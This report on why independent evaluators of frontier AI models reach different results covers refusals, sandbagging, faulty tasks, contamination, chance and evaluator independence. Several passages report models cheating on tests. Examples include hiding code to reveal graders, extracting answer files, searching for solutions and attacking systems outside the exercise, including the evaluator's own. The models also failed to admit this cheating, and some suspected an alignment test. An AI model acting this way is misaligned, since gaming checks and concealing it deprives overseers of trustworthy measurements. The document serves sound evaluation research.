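If a model refuses a task because it looks dangerous, most scoring systems record a failure. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model refuses 20 and solves 48 of the rest. One evaluator could report 48%, while another could leave out the refusals and report 60%. The higher figure could also misstate the model's ability, because models may refuse mostly the hardest and most harmful tasks.

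Evaluators handle refusals differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals as zero when measuring models working alone on one virology test. For its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

A refusal is weak evidence about what a model can do. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found one attack pattern that made the model produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many test results were affected by refusals.

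A model could also lower its score on purpose, or sandbag, which is harder to detect than a refusal. Apollo, another outside evaluator, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered almost everything correctly. This is some evidence that sandbagging did not distort GPT-5.5's scores, but in 52% of those runs the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison runs.

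### Broken tasks

Carlini also found faults in nine CORE-Bench tasks. In some, the grading software rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Others had vague instructions, and the software accepted only one of the valid readings. One task needed a dataset no longer online. The Princeton team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed the ninth, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. Together, the better harness and the corrections raised the model's score from 42% to 95%.

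Most of these faults went unnoticed at first because the best models scored only about 20% when the team built the test and rarely got far enough to run into them. A test that worked well for several years can therefore start to understate what new models can do. In METR's harness comparison, the scoring code similarly rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

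Two evaluators get different scores on faulty tasks if only one of them reads the failed runs and repairs the tasks. Faults can also raise a score, for instance if the task's designers left the answer in a hidden file.

### Cheating

A model cheats on a test when it gets credit through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task's designers never intended. If the evaluator doesn't notice, the score is too high. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from cheating, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

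With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its simple harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
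|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Two evaluators could agree on every instance of cheating in the same records and still publish estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how they score the runs with cheating. None of the three scoring methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

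Evaluators also differ in how much cheating they catch. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute used an AI model to search the records of its hacking tests and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

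When UK AISI asked the models about this behaviour, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. It was often missing from their written reasoning too. An evaluator that relies on a model's own account will accept more false successes than one that checks every action. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results include undetected cheating.

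A broken task can also encourage cheating. UK AISI accidentally gave one model a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways around it, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. If the attempt had worked, the task might have counted as solved. The break-in would still have been evidence of hacking ability, though not of the ability the task was designed to measure.

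### Contamination

Contamination means that the answers were in the model's training data or that the model could look them up during the test. Like cheating, it makes a score too high. It can also affect human participants. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for one biology test early after a few participants found its questions online.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. An evaluator can compare the model's score on questions the developer has seen with its score on private questions, such as the 50 that Epoch withheld from OpenAI. But on 50 questions, a model whose true score is 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37%, so this comparison would reveal only severe contamination.

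Contamination is probably not the main reason for the o3 gap. If o3 had learned FrontierMath answers in training, this would probably have raised Epoch's score too, except on any questions new to the updated release.

### Chance and model versions

Models don't do the same thing every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

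Suppose two evaluators each give a model 30 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten of them. If each evaluator runs every task once, their scores will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, even with identical methods. Running each task six times, as METR does, would reduce the gap to between 2 and 3 points.

The evaluators may also have tested different versions of the model. UK AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and got through 22 of its 32 steps on average, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. The institute later received a newer version, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

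The newer version's improvement over the early one could be luck. If two versions each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence that it was stronger. If one outside evaluator had tested the early version and another the newer one, they could have reported different results and both been right.

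### Different questions

Evaluators may also set up their tests differently because they want to know different things. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim that a test can support:

- **The limit of a capability.** The evaluator tries to find out the most a model can do, so it should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
- **A comparison between models.** The evaluator wants to know which model is better, so it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them, and use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses.
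- **The strength of safeguards.** The evaluator leaves the safeguards on and attacks them as hard as a realistic attacker would, with a defined budget.

A test that suits one of these purposes can be misleading when used for another. When UK AISI tracks progress in hacking, it uses a simple harness and only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It says this understates what the models can do. In its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens. AISI could therefore publish two quite different impressions of one model, and a reader who took the result from the simpler setup as the model's limit would underestimate the danger.

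When a model is tested with its safeguards on, a low score may show only that the filters work. Someone who steals the model or gets past the filters could still use the capability. But a safeguard test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the risk.

OpenAI, which has an interest in how others test its models, sensibly asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex.

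The o3 gap looks mostly like a difference of this kind. Dataconomy reports that Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of research, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 used a lot of computing power on each answer. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's 10%. The 25% showed how far OpenAI could push an early version of the model, and the 10% was a better guide to what customers would get. Epoch's result would be an elicitation failure only if someone used it to estimate the most o3 could do.

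### Two answers on whether AI helps novices in biology

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether AI could help an untrained person work with viruses. In one, Zhang and colleagues from Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities gave people with little or no laboratory experience eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

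*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The novices had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy, with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

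Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models cannot explain much of the difference in results. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers, and almost 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

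Chance explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI.

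Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range in the computer study. The two figures measure different things, and the combined analysis was not part of the original plan, but the results suggest that the gap is not due to luck alone.

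The most important difference is probably in the tasks. A model can answer a written question directly, but someone in a laboratory also has to keep cells free of contamination, judge whether they look healthy and choose the right materials. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also gave bad advice on some tasks, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

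Elicitation failure may also have played a part. A researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of struggling cells might have helped the model diagnose the problem. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so the trial gives little reason to think heavier use would have closed the gap. In the computer study, too, models working alone often beat the novices using them, but the novices still gained a great deal.

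So the two studies are compatible. In mid-2025, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions and probably helped them modestly, if at all, with practical laboratory work. An assessment that cited only one of the studies would misrepresent the danger. Both studies are out of date for the models of late 2026.

### When elicitation failure is the likeliest explanation

Two evaluators may get different results because one of them failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, but this is only one of several explanations, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether it is the right one. For example, a larger budget raised UK AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, but counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even more.

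The lower score most likely understates what the model can do if both evaluators tested the same version on the same tasks and scored them the same way, but the evaluator with the lower score used a smaller budget or a weaker harness. The case is stronger if that score was still rising when the budget ran out, or if most of the failures were on long tasks. The higher score also has to hold up after someone checks the successful runs for cheating. Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench fits most of this description, since the model and the tasks stayed the same while the harness changed.

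Other explanations are more likely if the evaluators made only a few attempts, tested versions from different months or were trying to answer different questions. If the higher score comes from public tasks or from runs that nobody has reviewed, the evaluator with the lower score may well be right.

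## What to conclude when two evaluators agree or disagree

In an invented example, two evaluators use the same 20 tasks to test whether a model can break into practice servers. Evaluator A sees the model solve 6 of them and evaluator B sees it solve 13. After both have recorded their findings, they can look for the cause of the gap in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

### Step 1: rule out chance

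A model doesn't always do the same thing twice, so A and B would get different results on some tasks even if they used identical methods. They therefore need to compare results task by task:

| | B: solved | B: not solved |
|---|---|---|
| A: solved | 5 | 1 |
| A: not solved | 8 | 6 |

The 11 tasks with matching results don't show which evaluator's set-up works better. Of the other nine, eight favour B and one favours A. If the set-ups were equally good, each of the nine would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹, or about 0.04. Treating the results as two unrelated samples of 20 gives about 0.06, because it ignores that both evaluators used the same tasks.

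Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but still a possible one. Evaluators who compared 25 capabilities this way would expect about one gap this large by chance. The test can also miss real differences. If A and B disagree on five tasks or fewer, it can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every disagreement favours B. In that case, the evaluators should rerun the disputed tasks before concluding that the set-ups are equally good.

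### Step 2: check that both tested the same thing

The evaluators next compare exactly which model version each of them tested, which safeguards were active and what question each test was meant to answer. If the versions differ, one evaluator has to repeat its test on the other's version. Otherwise, nobody can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the harness.

If the evaluators were asking different questions, both scores could be correct, and the evaluators would report them separately. For instance, A may have kept to a small fixed budget to compare this model with last year's.

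In the example, both evaluators tested the same version of the model with its filters off to find the most it could do. But A allowed 2 million tokens per task and used a simple harness, while B allowed 20 million and used a harness that let the model keep notes.

### Step 3: read the transcripts

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model could solve more tasks with more engineering effort. To judge that, someone has to read what the model did. Each transcript can be as long as dozens of pages, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, but the comparison in step 1 leaves only 18 transcripts to read, from nine disputed tasks.

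The evaluators look for cheating in B's eight extra successes, and for refusals and broken tools in A's failures on the same tasks. They do the reverse for the one task that only A's runs solved. They should also check the five shared successes for cheating, since a leaked password would help the model in both tests.

For larger tests, software can do the first pass. CAISI gives AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each test, plus a category for anything else. Its staff confirmed by hand every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

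Evaluator A looks better if B's successes turn out to be cheating, and B looks better if they are genuine, so the two should agree on what counts as cheating before they start reading. A third reader should decide the cases they can't settle.

In the example, the model achieved one of B's eight extra successes by finding a password file that the task's designers had left on the server by mistake. That success doesn't count, so B's score falls to 12. A's transcripts for the other seven tasks show that the model refused one, the command line crashed on two, and the model reached the token limit while still working on four.

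The disagreements now split 7 to 1, and the chance of a split at least that uneven by luck alone is about 0.07. Disqualifying one success has made luck a noticeably more plausible explanation. But three of A's failures are also almost no evidence about the model's ability.

### Step 4: exchange set-ups

The teams first delete the password file and repair A's command line. A's team then runs the test with B's harness and budget, and B's team uses A's. Each team also repeats its own test, so that the comparison uses only new results.

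The exchange can produce four patterns:

| A's team with B's set-up | B's team with A's set-up | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A's set-up failed to draw out the ability. |
| Low | High | The teams work differently. B's staff may fix problems during runs, or grade more generously. |
| High | High | A's first result was unlucky or came from a fault that is now gone. |
| Low | Low | B's first result was lucky, or it depends on having both B's staff and B's set-up. |

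The repeat tests help confirm the last two explanations. If both exchanged runs score high but A's own repeat is still low, A's first result wasn't just bad luck, and B's staff and B's set-up are each enough on their own to raise the score. If both exchanged runs score low but B's own repeat is high again, B's result probably depends on combining B's staff with B's set-up.

Suppose the model solves 8 tasks when A's team runs A's set-up and 7 when B's team runs it, but 13 and 12 when the same teams run B's set-up. The scores depend much more on the set-up than on the team, so A's low result was mostly an elicitation failure. Running B's harness with A's token limit would show how much of the gap comes from the token limit.

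The exchange takes more resources than any other step, here 80 runs plus the work of getting an unfamiliar harness to function. It also makes the evaluators less independent, because each team learns the other's methods and may reuse them on the next model. They should therefore use the exchange only for gaps that the earlier steps don't explain and that could change a decision about the model.

### Why the higher result stands

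Once the evaluators have checked B's successes, they should treat B's result as the finding, even if nobody learns why A's was lower. A valid success proves that the model has the ability, even if it failed in other tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which a new harness raised the share of memory flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%.

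Kaur (2026) quantifies the same asymmetry in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a testing procedure produces a false success 5% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 20. A failure hardly changes the odds if even a model with the ability would rarely succeed.

But Kaur also shows when a failure is useful evidence. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

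A test that finds no harmful answers is also weaker evidence when the behaviour is rarer. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. Finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

The model's failures in A's tests would therefore deserve more weight if A could show that its set-up nearly always brings out this ability in models known to have it. Few evaluators have shown this, and in the example the exchange showed that the model could do tasks it had failed in A's set-up.

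The rule works best when applied to each task separately. B's runs validly solved 12 of the 20 tasks and A's runs solved one more, so the model had solved 13 at least once before the exchange. That total shows what the model can do and the average score per run shows how reliably it does it, but neither shows whether practice servers are a good stand-in for real ones.

### Upward bias

Taking the higher of two noisy scores exaggerates how well a model usually does. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and two equally good evaluators run every task once. Each evaluator will average 10 successes, but the higher of their two scores will average about 11.3. If the developer's threshold is 12 tasks, a single evaluator would find that the model reached it 25% of the time. At least one of two evaluators would do so 44% of the time, and at least one of five 77% of the time.

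Whether this is an error depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures whether the model can do a task at all, a lucky success still counts, because an attacker can also keep trying until something works. If it measures how often the model succeeds, the evaluators should use their first results only to choose the better set-up, then run that set-up again and report the new score. The new score has no upward bias because nobody selected it for being high. In the example, the two fresh runs of B's set-up average 12.5.

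B might also have reached its result with a budget that no attacker could afford. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $200 and one in ten works, a success costs about $2,000. A regulator can then judge who would pay that much.

### The developer's incentive

Under this rule, adding an evaluator can raise the result but never lower it. A developer that chooses its own evaluators therefore has a reason to pick two weak ones. If both miss a capability, their agreement will look like confirmation that the model lacks it.

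Averaging the two scores would make this worse, because a developer could hire a weak evaluator alongside a strong one to lower the combined score. In the example, the 12 and 6 would become 9. Under the higher-result rule, a weak evaluator can't cancel a checked success, so the developer gains only if both evaluators are weak. That is harder to arrange than finding one weak evaluator, which would be enough if the law required only one.

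The rule can't remove the incentive, though. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, or test them on models with known capabilities. Exchanges would also help, because they would create a record of any evaluator whose set-up repeatedly produced lower scores than others.

### What happens to the release in the meantime

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims. They propose that regulation could stop further development and certain kinds of deployment if a developer can't do this. One of these assumptions is that the evaluators adequately drew out the model's abilities. An unexplained gap between two evaluators' results is fairly direct evidence against it, so on this view the developer should delay the release.

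When the evaluators disagree, a workable default is for the developer to treat the higher result as correct until someone explains the difference. The developer could release the model with the safeguards appropriate to that result, and relax them later if B's successes turn out to be invalid. Stopping releases over every gap seems excessive, since chance alone produces some gaps and one careless evaluator could hold up a harmless model.

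That only works if the developer keeps control of the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or add safeguards, so an open release should wait at least until the evaluators have finished reading the transcripts.

A deadline would keep either side from gaining by delay. Comparing records and reading 18 transcripts should take days, so a regulator could allow two weeks for the first three steps and let the higher result stand if nobody has refuted it by then. A panel could decide whether a disputed success was valid, but it should not be able to vote down a success that has passed the checks, since arbitrators in breast screening sometimes dismissed correct findings.

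### When the evaluators agree

Two evaluators can report the same score but disagree about which tasks the model solved. If each sees the model solve 10 of 20 tasks, but only five of those are the same, the model has solved 15 different tasks. Comparing results task by task is therefore worthwhile even when the totals match.

When both evaluators find the capability, reading a few of the successful transcripts is a cheap way to check for a shared false alarm.

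Agreement that a capability is absent is harder to interpret. Suppose that 30% of comparable models have the capability, and that each evaluator misses it 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. After one negative finding, the chance that this model has the capability falls from 30% to 12.5%. A second negative finding lowers it to 4.5% if the evaluators' errors are unrelated, but only to 8.9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the evaluators always make the same mistakes, it stays at 12.5%.

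Before relying on two evaluators' failure to find a dangerous capability, a regulator should ask what the evaluations had in common and whether either evaluator's scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

### Estimating what both evaluators missed

A method called capture–recapture can estimate how many problems two evaluators both missed. A problem could be any distinct harmful thing the model can do, such as exploiting a particular type of software flaw. Ecologists use the method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

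Suppose A finds 12 problems, B finds 10, and 6 are the same. A found 6 of B's 10, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the problems, its 12 are 60% of the total, which must be 20. In general:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the evaluators found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 19.4, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 25, so there could be anywhere from zero to about nine unseen problems.

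#### Why shared methods make the estimate too low

The formula works only if the second evaluator is no more likely to find the problems the first one found than the problems it missed. Suppose the model has 40 problems, 20 of which neither evaluator's method can reveal. A could still find 12 of the other 20 and B could find 10, with 6 in common. The formula would again give a total of 20 problems, but the two evaluators would have missed 24.

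Copying also lowers the estimate. If B had borrowed some of A's prompts and the overlap had risen to 9, the formula would give a total of 13.3 problems. The evaluators would have found 13 between them, so their search would look almost complete.

The size of the error follows from the covariance in the joint-miss formula. If the evaluators find shares f₁ and f₂ of the problems, then on average, approximately:

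estimated total = true total × f₁f₂ ÷ (f₁f₂ + covariance)

If two evaluators each find 70 of 100 problems, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they will find about 80. The capture-recapture formula, which estimates the total from the overlap between their findings, will give about 82. That implies about two problems remain, when the real number is nearly 20.

If the evaluators tend to find different things, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, which is another reason to choose evaluators with different methods.

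#### Experience in software inspection

Software engineers have used this method to decide whether to inspect a document again. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the method to Mills, who planted artificial faults in programs and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real faults remained. But planted faults tended to be easier to find. Others later used the overlap between the faults found by two testers instead.

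Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best kind of model, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

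*Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) reached a more favourable conclusion from computer simulations. The best model for two inspectors allowed them to differ in ability, and it led to better decisions than never inspecting again, though that is a low standard. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on experience, but AI evaluators have no comparable experience yet.

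The method can fail badly when two sources miss the same things. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried to count the AI agent actions missing from incomplete logs, and deliberately interrupted two logs at the same time. Using those logs alone, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. A different estimate, which also used a record of the system's final state, had an interval that contained the true number in 269 of the same runs. That record had different gaps, because it missed actions that the agents later undid rather than those lost in the interruption.

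Theodoro also found that records must be matched exactly. Two evaluators would need to agree on when two findings are the same problem, because counting similar problems as one would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

For AI evaluators, the estimate of unseen problems is useful mainly as a warning. If it is high, they should keep testing. But it may be low because both evaluators tend to miss the same problems.

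### What each report must record

Readers can interpret agreement or disagreement between evaluators only if the evaluators' reports explain how they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for such reports, developed with advice from 23 experts. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores such as those of human experts, and interpretation. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion.

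STREAM currently applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cyberattacks. It covers only how a test is reported, so a poor test can get a full score if the report describes it completely.

| Purpose | What each evaluator must record | What STREAM requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out chance | the result of every run on every task | summary scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
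| Confirm that both tested the same thing | model version, active safeguards, refusals and the question asked | all of these |
| Check successes and failures | full transcripts, grading method and rules for counting cheating | the grading method and a sample answer |
| Exchange set-ups | a working copy of the harness, with prompts, tools, token limits and sampling settings | a detailed description |
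| Apply the decision rule | which scores would show that the capability is present or absent | these scores, and whether the evaluator set them before testing |

Two evaluators would therefore have to go beyond STREAM in two ways. They would need results for each task to run the paired test, because the totals of 6 and 13 fit many patterns of overlap. They would also need each other's transcripts and code, which rarely belong in a public report.

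Setting cut-off scores in advance matters most for negative findings. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice biology test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A score below the 60% that novices achieve would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence of expert skill. An evaluator that chose the cut-off after seeing the score could make almost any result look reassuring.

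STREAM also calls for reporting notable disagreements and how the people involved dealt with them. In one invented example, three of eight team members object to a risk rating. Outside experts uphold the rating two to one, and the company keeps it but adds monitoring and moves the next evaluation earlier. The example report describes the objections as well as the outcome, so readers can judge whether the objections were reasonable.

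Some details would help attackers. STREAM lets a developer omit these from the public report if it shares them with an independent body, which then confirms in the report that the developer has done so. Two evaluators could use the same arrangement. The body that receives their separate findings would also keep their transcripts and harnesses until the evaluators need to exchange them.

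## How to divide the work between two evaluators

A regulator that wants two evaluators to test the same model could divide the work in four ways:

- **Full duplication.** Both evaluators test every capability on the regulator's list, each with its own tasks and harness.
- **A shared core.** Both test the most dangerous capabilities and split the rest of the list.
- **A challenger.** One evaluator tests everything, and the other then tries to disprove its negative findings.
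- **Repeat checks.** One evaluator tests everything, and the other retests a random sample.

With full duplication, each evaluator can catch what the other misses, but both spend money finding the same capabilities. A challenger avoids that waste because one verified success is enough to show that the model has a capability. However, it can't start until the first evaluator has finished, and it knows that someone else has already tried and failed. With a shared core, the evaluators can catch each other's misses only on the capabilities in the core. Repeat checks cost the least and probably help mainly by keeping the first evaluator careful, as they may have done in Gujarat.

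METR has done work similar to a challenger's. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, that also revealed new weaknesses. Both exercises tested monitoring rather than capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence for this design.

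### An illustration with a fixed budget

No published study seems to compare these designs on AI models, so this comparison uses invented numbers. A regulator has $2 million and a list of 40 capabilities, 20 of which the model has. A normal evaluation costs $1 million and takes four weeks, with half the money going to set-up and half to testing. It misses 30% of the capabilities the model has. Half of these misses happen because the method could never reveal the capability, and half happen by chance.

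Suppose neither evaluator's method can reveal a certain 10% of capabilities, and each evaluator cannot find another 5% that the other could. The correlation between their misses is then about 0.25, close to the estimates from software testing and breast screening. The table counts a capability as missed only if nobody finds it.

| How the regulator spends $2 million | Capabilities missed | Time |
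|---|---|---|
| One evaluator with the whole budget | 15.5% | 8 weeks |
| Full duplication | 14.3% | 4 weeks |
| Shared core of 20 capabilities, the other 20 split | 17.6% | 4 weeks |
| Challenger | 12.2% | 6 weeks |
| Repeat checks on 8 capabilities | 17.3% | about 6 weeks |

The challenger does best because the first evaluator has already found 14 of the 20 capabilities the model has. That leaves 26 possible capabilities to check, so the challenger can test each one about one and a half times as much. But if the challenger expected to fail and did only half the testing, the miss rate would be 15.9%, slightly worse than with one evaluator.

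The regulator could reduce this risk by hiding the first evaluator's results. It could add six of the 14 confirmed capabilities to the challenger's list without saying which they are. The challenger would then have 32 capabilities to test, and if it worked at full effort, the miss rate would be 13.1%. A bonus for each success that passes a check for cheating would also give the challenger a reason to keep trying.

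The shared core design misses the most on average, but it misses only 11.8% inside the core, compared with 23.4% outside it. This design makes sense if the core contains the capabilities that could do the most harm. Repeat checks look poor partly because the calculation assumes that the first evaluator works equally hard under every design. They could be worth the money if the first evaluator would work less carefully without them.

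If each test were only as thorough as in a normal evaluation, full duplication would cost $2 million, the challenger design about $1.8 million, the shared core $1.75 million and repeat checks $1.6 million. Repeat checks cost that much because the second evaluator has to build its own harness. Borrowing the first evaluator's harness would cut the total to about $1.1 million, but the checks would then have the same blind spots.

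The ranking depends on how much the two evaluators' blind spots overlap. If both had the same blind spots, one evaluator with the whole budget would do best, missing 15.5%, compared with 16.0% for the challenger design and 17.6% for full duplication.

Six weeks may also be longer than a developer will allow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a practical compromise, both evaluators could test the core separately, then use the last few days to challenge each other's negative findings.

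### Who appoints and pays

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose two weak ones, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, a system that included random assignment and a fixed fee from a central fund made pollution auditors far more accurate. That evidence does not come from AI evaluations, and AI companies' current arrangements do not include random assignment.

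Evaluators currently have different funding arrangements. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply access and tokens. Anthropic is paying for its own evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

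*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

Rules for evaluator independence are hard to write well. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models.

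Even an evaluator with government funding may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if the developer decides who tests the next model. Gyges (2026) makes a similar objection to METR's role in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. The body that appoints the evaluators therefore also needs the power to give them access to the developer's models. It could choose both evaluators from an approved list, pay them a fixed fee from a levy on developers, and appoint them for several releases at a time.

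### How different the two should be

Using evaluators with different methods helps guard against shared errors. The evidence for this is by analogy, mainly from the software experiment in which a code reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than two people using the same method. Before appointing a pair, the regulator could ask each candidate where its tasks come from, which harness it uses and which AI models grade its results. It could also try both candidates on a model with known capabilities, because an evaluator with a very different method is of little use if it rarely finds anything.

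Differences in staff are harder to arrange in a small field. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

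Neither fact shows that an evaluator's results are wrong. But people who trained together and read the same papers may think of the same attacks, so two evaluators from the same circle could share more blind spots. One option is to pair a general AI evaluator with a specialist in the subject, such as a biosecurity group, as long as both test the same capability.

### What access a full evaluation needs

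Two evaluators who both lack the same access can miss the same capability. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | minimal | a minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | also see some internal data, such as log-probabilities | substantial | a significant jump in capability |
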